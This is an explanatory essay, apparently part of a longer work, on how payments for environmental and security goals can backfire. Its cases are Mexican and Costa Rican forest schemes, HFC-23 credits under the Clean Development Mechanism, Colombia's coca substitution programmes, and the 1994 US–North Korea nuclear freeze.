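Owners in Mexico could enrol part of a property and clear the rest. Alix-Garcia and colleagues checked for this by examining the unenrolled land in communal properties, where many households share ownership. On average, extra clearing there cancelled about 4% of the programme's benefit.

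In the poorest quarter of communal properties, however, the extra clearing on unenrolled land exceeded the forest saved on enrolled parcels, so the programme increased deforestation. Enrolled parcels averaged about 800 hectares and the rest of the property about 7,000, so saving 1.2% of the parcel would protect about 10 hectares, and clearing an extra 0.14% of the rest would cancel out that gain. In the richest quarter, clearing decreased on the unenrolled land too.

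One possible explanation is that poor farmers who want to plant more land cannot borrow to buy seed and fertiliser, and the payment gives them the cash. Consistent with this, clearing moved to unenrolled land in places without commercial banks, although such places differ from richer ones in many other ways. The study found no similar effect on private properties, but the researchers did not know the boundaries of those properties and had to search the surrounding land instead.

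Payments can also shift clearing to other land by raising food prices. Near an isolated town, high enrolment can raise prices enough for other farmers to clear more, and paid landowners may add to demand by spending their money on more food. In places with few roads and very high enrolment within 50 kilometres, clearing around the properties studied was 1.1 percentage points higher than where enrolment was low, where it averaged 1.3%. Alix-Garcia and colleagues do not consider this conclusive, because enrolment may have been high in places that were losing more forest for other reasons.

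Payments can save more where more forest is at risk. *How Effective Are Biodiversity Conservation Payments in Mexico* estimates that, in 13 communities in the southern state of Chiapas, another Mexican scheme saved forest equal to 12% to 14.7% of the enrolled area. However, the rules were broken on some enrolled plots, as one might expect where clearing is more tempting.

### Costa Rica's early payments

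Costa Rica's programme, which began in 1997, inspired many others but had little measurable effect on forest clearing in its first years. *Costa Rica's Payment for Environmental Services Program* (Sánchez-Azofeifa, Pfaff and colleagues, 2007) used satellite maps to compare clearing across the country, allowing for differences in slope, farming potential and distance to markets. Between 1997 and 2000, areas with more payments did not have significantly less clearing.

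Robalino and Pfaff (2013), in *Ecopayments and Deforestation in Costa Rica*, estimate that the payments saved at most two of every 1,000 enrolled hectares a year. The main reason is that hardly anyone was clearing forest. A 1996 law had already banned it, and deforestation had fallen sharply since the 1980s.

The way the programme chose payees made matters worse. It accepted applicants in order of arrival and paid every owner the same amount for conservation, $210 a hectare over five years, or $42 a year. Cattle ranching could earn from $8 to $125 a hectare a year, depending on the land. Owners who could earn only $8 had a strong reason to apply, but their land was the least likely to become pasture. Robalino and Pfaff found that enrolled land faced a lower threat of clearing than other land.

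Pfaff, Robalino and Sanchez-Azofeifa (2008), in *Payments for Environmental Services*, note that one of the programme's goals was to transfer money to landowners. Paying people who would never have cleared their land still served that goal. The payments may also have made owners more willing to accept the ban on clearing, but comparing enrolled with unenrolled land would not reveal this effect because the ban covered both.

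But low additionality is very expensive for a payer who mainly wants to prevent clearing. The Ugandan programme paid owners about $116 for each hectare of tree loss it prevented. The Mexican programme paid $27 a hectare a year for two or three years, which came to roughly $4,500 to $6,750 for each hectare of loss prevented. In Costa Rica the figure was at least $21,000. The comparison is rough because the three studies measured tree loss differently. But the annual payments per hectare were fairly similar, so most of the difference comes from how much clearing there was to prevent.

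### Choosing whom to pay

A payer can prevent more clearing by predicting which landowners are likely to clear and offering them money first. Costa Rica moved towards this approach after 2000. *Deforestation Impacts of Environmental Services Payments* (Robalino, Pfaff and colleagues) found that targeting areas under deforestation pressure increased the potential effect of payments made between 2000 and 2005, although owners would still have cleared fewer than one in 100 enrolled parcels a year without payment. *Can we increase the impacts from payments for ecosystem services* (Robalino, Pfaff and colleagues, 2021) reports that the programme's effect grew over time and that choosing locations better could increase it further.

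Auctions help when the payer does not know how little each owner would accept. Owners state their price and the payer takes the best offers, so the payer overpays less. But choosing the lowest bids can reduce additionality, because owners who never meant to clear their forest can accept very little.

Suppose one owner asks for $10 a hectare and has a 1% chance of clearing the land this year, while another asks for $40 and has a 20% chance. The first offer costs $1,000 for each hectare the payer expects to save, and the second costs $200. An auction therefore raises additionality only if the payer divides each bid by the risk of clearing, or invites bids only from owners whose land is at similar risk.

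There is little evidence on how well auctions work in practice. *Incentives for climate mitigation in the land use sector*, a systematic review, describes a trial in Malawi that allocated tree-planting contracts to one group by lottery and to another by auction. The lottery group planted trees on somewhat more plots than a comparison group, but the auction group showed no significant increase. Because the contracts were for planting trees, the trial provides little evidence on whether auctions could help protect existing forest.

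Targeting payments at threatened land has drawbacks too. In Mexico the programme prevented more clearing in richer municipalities, so a payer that cares only about trees might move money away from the poor. Targeting also gives owners, like the seller in Harstad's model, a reason to make their land look threatened. Payers can limit this by judging risk from features an owner cannot change, such as slope and distance from a market, instead of from recent clearing or the owner's stated plans.

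## Waste gas and coca: payments that increased the harm

A forest owner who wants to be paid can make their land look threatened. In two other programmes, payees seem to have increased the harm that the programme was meant to reduce. Chemical plants made extra waste gas because a UN scheme rewarded them for destroying it, and Colombian farmers planted coca after hearing that the government would help coca growers who gave it up.

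The plants were already producing the gas and raised their output to be paid for more of it. In Colombia, people who grew no coca also had a reason to start, because only growers would qualify for payment. These two problems need different remedies, and a rule that prevents one can encourage the other.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon. Factories that make it also produce some HFC-23, a waste gas. The UN scheme assumed that HFC-23 warms the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Most producers in rich countries were already destroying their HFC-23 voluntarily, while those in developing countries released it into the air.

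The scheme was the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Developing countries had no emission limits under the Protocol, but a project there could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that it kept out of the air. Governments and firms in rich countries bought the credits, and each credit allowed them to emit one more tonne. The scheme therefore avoided raising total emissions only if each credit stood for a tonne that would otherwise have been emitted.

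Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 cost about €3,000 and earned 11,700 credits, worth €117,000 at €10 each. Almost every HCFC-22 plant in the developing world joined the scheme. The 19 participating plants were expected to earn about 82 million credits a year, worth roughly €820 million. Destroying all the developing world's HFC-23 would have cost only about $31 million a year. In Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), the researcher Michael Wara complained that this one industry was absorbing the money rich countries meant for cutting emissions in poorer ones.

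Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 a year and produces 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, a typical rate for plants in the scheme. The table uses prices from around 2005 to 2007.

| | Per tonne of HCFC-22 | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income from selling the refrigerant | €1,600 | €16.0 million |
| Income from credits | €3,510 | €35.1 million |
| Cost of destroying the waste gas | €90 | €0.9 million |
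| Credits minus cost of destruction | €3,420 | €34.2 million |

The waste gas is worth more than twice as much as the product. If a tonne of refrigerant costs €1,400 to make, the plant can give the refrigerant away and still earn about €2,000.

The plant also loses money if it runs more cleanly. One advanced plant in the United States produced only about 1.4 tonnes of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Matching that rate would cost the plant in the example about €1,825 per tonne of HCFC-22, more than the refrigerant sells for.

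China, where most of the plants were, taxed the income from these credits at 65%. That would leave the example plant with €1,140 a tonne after paying to destroy the gas, so it could no longer profit from making refrigerant and giving it away, but it could still break even by selling the refrigerant at €260 a tonne. The tax also gave the Chinese government a financial reason not to ban the release of HFC-23, since a ban could have made the plants ineligible for credits.

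### Did the plants make more waste?

The CDM's board recognized the danger early. It admitted only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, gave no credits for added capacity, and capped the waste rate it would credit at 3%. Plants could still manipulate the scheme. One that expected credits could increase production during the baseline years, and one already in the scheme could produce up to its limit regardless of demand for refrigerant.

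There is some evidence that plants inflated their baselines. Plants in the scheme increased production by about 50% between 2002 and 2004, compared with the 33% that market analysts had predicted. But demand for air conditioning was also growing quickly in Asia, and the public data are not enough to separate the two causes.

The evidence that plants manipulated their output after joining is stronger. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used the projects' own data to compare periods when plants could claim credits with periods when they could not. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when it earned them nothing. If only technical limits had determined the waste rate, it would not have changed with the crediting periods. Schneider also found that the scheme's rules were the main influence on how much HCFC-22 the plants made. According to the campaign group EIA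 (2010), several plants produced lower or more variable amounts before they joined, then exactly the amount eligible for credits each year.

The World Bank defended the projects, but it was hardly neutral. Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants* reports that the bank had contracted to buy credits for about 130 million tonnes, worth some $2.2 billion, from two of the disputed Chinese plants.

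A more serious defence comes from Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*. They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013 and counted both the credits that represented no reduction and the reductions that earned no credits. For example, a plant that would have released 100 units of gas without the scheme, but has a baseline of 120, gets 20 undeserved credits. If it would later have released 140 units, with the same baseline, it destroys 20 units for which it earns nothing. Munnings and colleagues found that the two errors nearly cancelled out, so the projects had little net effect on emissions.

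This result depends on estimates of what the plants would have produced without credits, which nobody could observe. It is also a modest defence of the credits, because a credit is supposed to have no net effect on emissions. Buyers still paid far more than the cost of destroying the gas, and the plants had a reason to make more of it.

### Why the board found it hard to refuse

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) argues that the board might have issued undeserved credits even if it had known each plant's true baseline.

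In Calel's model, a firm first decides whether to start a polluting project that is worthwhile only with credits. The board then decides whether to issue them. Suppose the project would emit 100 tonnes without the destruction equipment and 5 with it, while the firm's alternative project would emit nothing, so the board would prefer the alternative. Once the firm has started the polluting project, refusing credits means 100 tonnes of emissions instead of 5, so the board issues them. The firm expects this and starts the project. If the board announces in advance that it will refuse, the firm has no reason to believe it.

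In the model, the firm keeps polluting if the board refuses. This assumption is plausible for a finished factory, but less so for output a plant could cut back. The model also leaves out what buyers do with the credits. If the plant destroys 95 tonnes and a European power company uses the 95 credits to emit 95 tonnes more, total emissions are 100, the same as if the board had refused. A board that counted the buyers' emissions would therefore have no climate reason to give in.

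Carbon Market Watch (2011) reported that the board suspended the crediting method for HFC-23 in 2010, after its expert panel confirmed major loopholes, and considered a revised version the following year. The European Union, the main market for the credits, banned them from its emissions trading system starting in 2013. China responded by threatening to release all its HFC-23 unless the EU reversed the ban, according to EIA's *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*. The payments had strengthened this hold-up by getting the industry used to making money from a gas that producers elsewhere destroyed at their own expense.

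Governments eventually made destroying the gas a legal duty. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer requires countries that join it to destroy HFC-23 from these factories as far as practicable from 2020. Such a duty also needs monitoring, because atmospheric measurements showed record global HFC-23 emissions in 2018 even though China and India had reported large cuts.

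Calel's preferred fallback was to pay for destruction directly from an international fund, which would cover the cost without creating a profitable market in waste. The Montreal Protocol already had a fund of this kind. *Polluting the Protocol* (EIA, 2024) reports the fund's estimate that its projects have cost an average of $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent prevented. That average covers many chemicals besides HFC-23, but the table's figures imply a similarly low cost for HFC-23, about €0.25 a tonne, when the credits were selling for €10.

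### Colombia's announcement of 2014

Colombia grows most of the world's coca, the raw material for cocaine. In May 2014, during peace talks in Havana, the government and the FARC guerrillas announced that they had agreed on a programme to help people who replaced coca with legal crops. It would serve communities affected by coca, especially poor farmers who lived off it, and would start only after a final peace agreement, which took another two and a half years.

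The area under coca grew from 48,000 hectares in 2013 to 171,000 in 2017. Mejía, Prem and Vargas (2019), in *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops*, attribute much of this increase to the announcement. Government negotiators noticed the problem during the talks and opposed individual cash payments from then on. The final agreement did not mention such payments, but the programme that followed in 2017, PNIS, did pay families cash, as people who had planted coca in the hope of being paid had anticipated.

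To infer why farmers planted coca, the study compared roughly 1,100 municipalities, using annual UN estimates of coca from satellite images. It used two measures of how strongly each municipality should have reacted to the announcement. The first was how well coca grows there, based on altitude, soil and rainfall. The second was the probability that the government would include the municipality in the programme, which the researchers predicted from its poverty and past coca cultivation because the announcement had emphasised both. They then checked whether coca increased more after May 2014 in municipalities that scored higher on either measure.

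After the announcement, coca expanded by an extra 0.3 hectares per 1,000 hectares of land where the index of growing conditions was one standard deviation above average. That increase was slightly larger than the average municipality's coca area before the announcement. Raising the predicted probability of inclusion from 5% to 5.5% was associated with an extra 0.14 hectares. Coca followed similar trends in high-scoring and low-scoring municipalities from 2011 to 2013, then began to diverge in 2014.

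Many Colombian and American politicians blamed the spread of coca on the government's 2015 decision to stop spraying the crop with the herbicide glyphosate from aircraft. Mejía and colleagues accounted for how much spraying each municipality had received before the ban, and their results barely changed. Coca also spread in protected areas, where aerial spraying had never been allowed. The researchers also considered whether the FARC had told farmers in its territory to plant coca, but accounting for the group's presence made little difference.

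Other causes are harder to exclude. Anything that made coca more profitable across the country would have encouraged the most planting where coca grows best. The Colombian peso, for example, fell sharply from mid-2014, which raised the local value of a drug sold abroad for dollars. The predicted probability of inclusion is a closer measure of the hope of payment, but it is based partly on past cultivation, and existing coca areas might have expanded fastest anyway. The announcement probably contributed to the surge, but the study may overstate how much. Gelvez and Angarita Serrano use a similar method in *Incentives war* and also find that the announcement increased cultivation.

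The study's data do not show how many growers were new either. It found no consistent evidence that coca became more concentrated within municipalities, as it might have if established growers had simply enlarged their fields. This fits with newcomers planting scattered plots but does not prove that they did.

PNIS rewarded starting to grow coca more than expanding an existing crop. According to Correio Braziliense's *O fazendeiro que quis abandonar o narcotráfico na Colômbia, mas não pôde* (2026), it offered each family 36 million pesos over two years. A family that already grew coca therefore had little reason to plant more, but a family without any could qualify with a small plot. Nobody knew the amount in 2014, but for a farmer who guessed it correctly and expected only a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, planting would still have been worth 3.6 million pesos on average, plus any income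 from selling the leaves while waiting. Coca can be ready to harvest within about a year, whereas a Ugandan landowner could not have grown a mature forest in time to qualify for payment.

### Why the coca stayed

Cultivation remained high after the programme began, and Mejía and colleagues think armed groups are part of the reason. The FARC disbanded, but other groups wanted the new coca and the income from it. The increase in coca cultivation was much larger where such groups had already been active. Between 2013 and 2018, attacks by groups other than the FARC became more likely in the municipalities best suited to coca and less likely elsewhere.

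However, armed groups might have moved to areas where coca was grown rather than caused farmers to keep growing it. Marín-Llanes, Fernández and colleagues (2025), who also studied the surge, found that it brought economic benefits without necessarily increasing violence. Coca may have persisted simply because it pays. Farmers can harvest it three or four times a year and transport it more easily than other crops, and they know what price they will get. Even farmers who planted it only to qualify for the programme would have had a good reason to keep growing it.

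### The growers who joined

About 100,000 families joined PNIS, and most seem to have kept their promise. They uprooted 46,008 hectares of coca between 2017 and 2022, and the UN's drugs office found that they had replanted only about 5%, according to El Espectador's *Coca, aspersión y sustitución*. But other farmers were planting, and the national total reached about 262,000 hectares in 2024. The low replanting rate is therefore weak evidence that the programme reduced coca overall.

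The government was much slower to deliver what it had promised. Blu Radio's *Cerca de 80.000 familias siguen esperando que el Estado cumpla la sustitución* reports, from a study by the Colombian think tank FIP, that only 3.5% of families had received everything in their plan when President Iván Duque left office in 2022. By July 2026, 58.7% of the 79,518 families still active in the programme had received everything, and 32,829 were waiting. The programme had cost about 2.72 trillion pesos. FIP could not tell from the public data whether the money had raised families' incomes.

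Perea, a farmer in Meta, uprooted his coca and planted cassava and bananas. Much of the promised help never came, and floods and a lack of roads made his crops hard to sell. He went back to coca in 2024. If the UN had stopped checking by then, the replanting rate would not include him.

Joining could also be dangerous. Armed groups killed dozens of local leaders who had promoted substitution, and El Espectador describes farmers being called traitors for signing up. The state was asking farmers in places it could not protect to stop growing coca for armed buyers.

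A successor programme, RenHacemos, began in 2025 and let families keep their coca for a transition period while they set up another source of income. That protects them if the government is late again, but it also makes it easier to take the money and keep growing coca. One family told AFP, in Swissinfo's *Pagar para arrancar plantas de coca*, that coca had brought in up to $2,500 every three months. Their first payment from the programme was just over $300. By June 2026, 90% of the 32,121 approved families had received a first payment, but only 7,657 had received the first delivery for their new farming projects.

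Infobae's *Sustitución de coca en Colombia* (2026) reports that the UN has verified 15,000 hectares of voluntary substitution under RenHacemos, or about 6% of the country's coca. Some of the remaining work depends on armed groups. In February 2026 one of them, the CNEB, agreed to support the removal of 30,000 hectares in two southern departments and not to interfere with the programme (Blu Radio's *Sustitución de 30.000 hectáreas de coca, nuevo compromiso en la mesa* (2026)). Such a group can allow or block the programme, and FIP warns that substitution could come to depend on the progress of peace talks. In late 2026 Colombians were again debating whether to spray coca from the air.

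### Which remedies would have worked?

A payer can base payments on what people were doing before they knew about the money. This stops people from expanding or taking up the activity to get paid, but only if the cut-off date is early enough. PNIS excluded coca planted after 10 July 2016, but that was more than two years after the announcement, and the area under coca had already doubled by the end of 2015. The government could have used the satellite maps for 2013. Mejía and colleagues recommend measuring cultivation at a very local level before a programme starts. The CDM's baseline years also came too late, because governments had created the scheme in 1997.

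An early cut-off excludes newcomers, who continue to cause harm. In 2013 China still had seven or eight HCFC-22 plants outside the CDM that released their waste gas. Colombian families who started growing coca after the cut-off had no legal income to fall back on, whatever their reason for planting. Paying them too would have encouraged others to start.

Caps on payments are better at discouraging existing participants from expanding than at keeping new ones out. If the CDM had credited only 1 tonne of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of refrigerant, the plant in the example would have gained nothing by producing HFC-23 above that ratio. But it would still have earned €1,170 in credits on each tonne of refrigerant, so the CDM would also have needed a strict limit on output. Schneider's proposal for an ambitious HFC-23 benchmark takes the same approach. In Colombia, a fixed payment per family capped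 what each grower could gain, but a family received as much for a tiny plot as for a large one. Paying per hectare would have made tiny plots less attractive but given existing growers a reason to plant more.

The payer can prevent both problems by announcing the programme without warning and setting a cut-off date that has already passed. The Colombian government could have done this in 2014, although the plan would have been hard to keep secret during peace talks with an armed group that had an interest in the terms. Surprise can also work only once. After PNIS and RenHacemos, a farmer might reasonably expect a third programme and plant coca to qualify, whatever the government says about cut-off dates.

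Payment followed by prohibition suits HFC-23 well. A fund can pay each factory for equipment, and the law can then require the factory to use it. Once everyone knows when the payments will end, companies have little to gain by opening new plants for the subsidy. There are also few factories, and inspectors know where they are. Coca was already illegal, so a later ban would have added little unless the state could enforce it across remote areas that armed groups controlled.

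Where a ban is so hard to enforce, the payment may have to make legal farming worthwhile. *When Do Property Rights Reduce Illicit Crops?* (Martínez-González, López-Uribe and Muñoz-Mora, 2026) studied another Colombian programme, which gave farmers in coca areas legal title to their land. Coca cultivation fell by 42% relative to neighbouring land without titles. The researchers identify connections to markets as the main constraint, since farmers with titles can plan for crops that take years to mature but still need roads to sell the harvest.

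## The 1994 agreement to pay North Korea for a nuclear freeze

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea stopped making plutonium in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The United States and its allies fell behind on providing them, much as Colombia's government fell years behind on its payments to families who had already uprooted their coca. North Korea secretly began work on a different way of making a bomb. The deal lasted eight years and then collapsed in about three months.

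The crisis began when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the evidence. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. In May 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for four or five bombs. William Perry, then US defence secretary, recalled in the 1999 *Perry Albright Press Briefing* that the United States had been within a day of imposing severe sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war.

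### What each side promised

North Korea agreed to shut down its small 5-megawatt reactor and stop building two larger ones of 50 and 200 megawatts. It also agreed to close the plant that separated plutonium from spent fuel and to let IAEA inspectors monitor all these sites.

In return, the United States promised 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil at first, then 500,000 tons a year until the first of two new reactors was running. The reactors, with a target date of 2003, would be light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, a type whose plutonium is harder to use in weapons. The United States also promised to ease sanctions and move towards normal diplomatic relations. In March 1995 it founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) with South Korea and Japan to deliver the oil and build the reactors. South Korea and Japan would pay for nearly all of the reactor project,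 which KEDO expected in 1998 to cost $4.6 billion.

Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994), the oil was meant to "offset the energy foregone" because of the freeze. Burning 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year in a typical power station produces about 190 megawatts continuously. That would be a reasonable replacement for all three of North Korea's reactors, but two were unfinished and reportedly none was connected to a power grid. In electricity, the payment was therefore clearly worth far more than what North Korea gave up, as the payee's condition requires. But North Korea was mainly giving up bombs, and nobody knew how much it valued them.

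### Why the reactors came last

The two sides would act in stages, which Milhollin (1995), in *Messages Behind the US-North Korean Nuclear Accord*, set out for a Senate committee.

| Planned dates | North Korea | United States and allies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994–2000 | Freezes its reactors and plutonium plant under inspection | Supply oil, ease sanctions, start building the new reactors |
| 2000–2003 | Opens two suspected waste sites, accounts for its past plutonium, sends the spent fuel abroad | Install the key nuclear parts, finish the first reactor |
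| 2003–2005 | Dismantles its old reactors and plutonium plant | Finish the second reactor |

The chief American negotiator, Gallucci (1995), explained in *Prepared Testimony of Ambassador At-Large Robert L. Gallucci* that the United States would "still be ahead of the game" if the deal collapsed before the reactors were complete, because North Korea had to act first. A late reward also becomes more valuable to the payee as it gets closer, which should give the payee more reason to comply.

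The United States also avoided a binding commitment. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the Agreed Framework as a legally unenforceable political agreement. The State Department had wanted the flexibility to respond to North Korea's behaviour, but by Schelling's reasoning that flexibility made American promises less credible. The administration had not needed Congress's approval for the agreement either. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won control of both houses, and many of them were hostile to the deal.

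North Korea kept its reactors, its plutonium plant and the 8,000 rods, so it could start up again if the payers stopped sending oil. This protected North Korea but left the payers exposed. Milhollin warned in January 1995 that North Korea could collect benefits for several years, then "kick out the inspectors" and make five more bombs from the rods.

Critics also disputed that North Korea was going first. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea to Get $2 Billion in Aid Before Nuclear Inspections* reported that much of the aid would come before North Korea had to accept full inspections. A half-built reactor would be of little use to North Korea, but the payers would already have spent money on it.

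### Late oil and later reactors

In 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year, with other countries paying the rest of the oil bill. The State Department asked 37 countries for help, but the results were disappointing. Kuwait refused several times. As in Harstad's model with many buyers, each government could hope that someone else would pay.

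KEDO began 1998 $47 million in debt. By mid-July it had delivered 152,000 of the 500,000 tons of fuel oil due by 20 October, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998). North Korea warned that the consequences could be "unpredictably serious" and began maintenance work at its plutonium plant. IAEA inspectors supervised the work, and the State Department did not consider it a breach.

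The Arms Control Association reported that the 1996–97 deliveries of heavy fuel oil finished late partly because North Korea had poor facilities for unloading and storing it. Deliveries then became more regular. Jones (1999) told Congress in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that North Korea had received 1.9 million tons by July 1999, at a cost of $222 million. North Korea may have used about 5% of the oil for unauthorised purposes, but heavy fuel oil is of little use for tanks or aircraft.

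The reactors were a much bigger failure. In June 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that they would not be ready until well beyond 2010. North Korea had by then frozen its plutonium programme for more than seven years, but it was still about as far from getting the reactors as when it signed the agreement.

Suppose North Korea valued the reactors at their cost of $4.6 billion, discounted the future at 10% a year (d = 0.9) and saw a 10% chance each year that the deal would collapse. In 2002, reactors due in 2003 would have been worth about $3.7 billion to it, and reactors due in 2011 about $0.7 billion. The true values were probably lower, because North Korea was supposed to repay the cost as an interest-free loan and needed a new power grid, costing up to $750 million, before it could use the electricity. But the delay removed most of the incentive that the reactors were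 meant to provide.

Both sides caused the delay. North Korea resisted taking South Korean reactors, and the payers took years to agree on how to share the cost. KEDO could not deliver the main nuclear parts until the IAEA had verified North Korea's past plutonium production. Nuclear Engineering International's *Another KEDO delay* reported that this would take three to five years even with full co-operation, and that North Korea refused to let the agency begin. The Agreed Framework tied verification to stages of construction, so North Korea could wait for construction to advance before allowing the inspections that KEDO needed to finish the reactors.

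Diplomatic progress was slow too. In January 1995 the United States relaxed a few restrictions on travel, telecommunications and financial transactions, but it did not substantially ease sanctions until 2000, after North Korea had suspended long-range missile tests. The two countries never opened their planned liaison offices. According to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin, 2005), from 1998 Congress required the president to certify progress in nuclear and missile talks before funding KEDO. The United States was now also asking for restraint on missiles, which the freeze had never covered.

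### The uranium route

The plutonium freeze itself held. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously, American-funded teams sealed the spent fuel rods in canisters, and the State Department told the Senate in 1998 that North Korea was meeting its basic commitments.

But a country can also make bombs from highly enriched uranium, which it produces in centrifuges. Satellites can detect the heat from a running reactor, whereas centrifuges can fit in an ordinary-looking building. North Korea was almost certain to be caught if it made plutonium at Yongbyon, but far less likely to be caught if it enriched uranium elsewhere. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1998 hearing, Gallucci acknowledged that the deal covered "a known set of facilities" and that there was always a risk of secret ones.

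The terms of the freeze did not mention centrifuges, but North Korea could not reasonably claim that they were allowed. The Agreed Framework obliged it to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. It also obliged North Korea to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to declare its nuclear material to inspectors.

American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that North Korea had started its centrifuge programme about two years earlier, although its contacts with A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology, probably went back further. North Korea may have turned to uranium because it could no longer make plutonium, in which case the freeze had shifted some of its weapons work to a method that inspectors were not monitoring. It may instead have doubted it would ever get its reactors and wanted insurance,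 which would also fit a start around 2000. Or it may always have meant to pursue both methods. The timing does not settle which explanation is right, but under any of them the inspectors at Yongbyon could truthfully report compliance while North Korea worked towards a bomb elsewhere.

### The collapse

In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang about enrichment. The Americans said the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. In November KEDO's board voted to suspend the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and restarted its plutonium facilities (Squassoni 2005, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*). In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later that year it said it had extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 rods.

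In 2004 The Washington Post reported that American officials were about to raise their estimate of North Korea's arsenal from "possibly two" weapons to at least eight (*U.S. to raise estimate of suspected weapons*). North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

In responding to the slow threat from the uranium plant, the payers had released a faster one from the stored rods. According to the Arms Control Association's *Deconstructed*, the CIA said in November 2002 that the plant might be producing material for two or more bombs a year by mid-decade, but there was no public evidence that North Korea had a working enrichment system. PBS reported that the stored rods could yield five or six bombs within months.

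The United States could have continued the oil deliveries, or merely slowed them, while it bargained over uranium, but a payee that still gets paid after being caught cheating has little reason to stop. The Bush administration also had little wish to save the deal. By January 2003, the Congressional Research Service (2003) listed terminating the Agreed Framework among the main elements of the administration's policy. President Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" a year earlier, so its leaders had reason to expect the payments to end whatever they did about uranium.

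American officials later became less sure how far the uranium programme had progressed by 2002. But in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The 2002 accusation therefore seems to have been right about North Korea's aims, even if it exaggerated how close the country was to achieving them.

### What the freeze prevented and what it cost

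GAO estimated that the small reactor produced about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year and that the two larger reactors would add 200 kilograms, enough for about 50 bombs at 4 kilograms each. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), Gallucci also gave a figure of 200 kilograms but said it was enough for nearly 30 bombs. Milhollin thought all three reactors together would produce at most 150 kilograms a year.

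The next table uses GAO's figures for output and assumes 6 kilograms per bomb. It covers the eight years to the end of 2002.

| Without the freeze | Plutonium made | Bombs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the small reactor runs | 56 kg | 9 |
| The larger reactors also run from 2000, at half output | 356 kg | 59 |
| The larger reactors also run from 1997, at full output | 1,256 kg | 209 |

The last row is unlikely. North Korea's economy was collapsing in the mid-1990s, and a famine killed an estimated one to two million people, so the government might have struggled to finish the reactors at all. Fuel also has to spend time in a reactor and then cool before anyone can extract the plutonium. In 1999, Perry estimated that Yongbyon could have made plutonium for "dozens" of bombs in the previous five years, which is closer to the middle row.

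The table leaves out the 8,000 rods because the freeze only delayed their use. The freeze had a more lasting effect on the larger reactors. They deteriorated during the halt in construction, and North Korea never completed them. Much of the benefit therefore lasted after the deal collapsed, although the size of that benefit depends on the baseline.

The United States gave KEDO $405 million between 1995 and 2004, by Manyin's count, and had spent another $27 million by mid-1998 on sealing the rods. South Korea and Japan spent about $1.5 billion on the new reactors, which KEDO abandoned in 2006. Other contributions brought the total to roughly $2 billion. That comes to about $220 million per bomb prevented if only the small reactor would have run, or $34 million on the middle estimate. Most of the money went to unfinished buildings that were of almost no value to North Korea.

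### Blackmail or broken promises?

Milhollin objected that North Korea was the only country to have joined the treaty and then openly broken its inspection obligations, and that the United States was rewarding it with oil and reactors. Other governments might conclude that they too would be rewarded for breaking their obligations. By the 1999 House hearing *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea II*, North Korea had become the largest recipient of American aid in East Asia, though much of that aid was food. According to Manyin, critics argued that the aid helped keep the regime in power and encouraged further "military blackmail".

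Events after the collapse support part of this criticism. From 2007 the United States and other countries again supplied oil in return for North Korea freezing and disabling the same plutonium facilities (Congressional Research Service, *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, 2009). By then North Korea already had a bomb. The aid stopped after North Korea left the talks in 2009 (Congressional Research Service, 2010).

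Defenders of the Agreed Framework argue that it bought eight years without new plutonium and may have avoided a war. Gallucci told the Senate in 1998 that about $50 million a year was little compared with the cost of moving American forces to Korea, let alone using them. Defenders say the deal failed because the payers neglected the reactors and then cut off the oil. This explains the return to plutonium better than it explains the centrifuges, which North Korea was pursuing while the oil was still arriving. But critics who say the deal merely financed delay undervalue the delay, and few had a safe alternative in 1994.

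Both sides had defaulted by October 2002, but some violations were easier to see than others. North Korea could not restart its reactor without breaking seals in front of inspectors, while the payers could fall seven years behind without announcing that they had broken a promise. Putting the largest reward last protected the payers from paying for nothing, but it also made it easy for them to default, and a new president could abandon his predecessor's promise.

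A payer can also default on a payee that is complying. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), a study of possible lessons for AI from such agreements, describes how the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. IAEA reports showed that Iran kept to its limits at first. It began to exceed them as American sanctions tightened.

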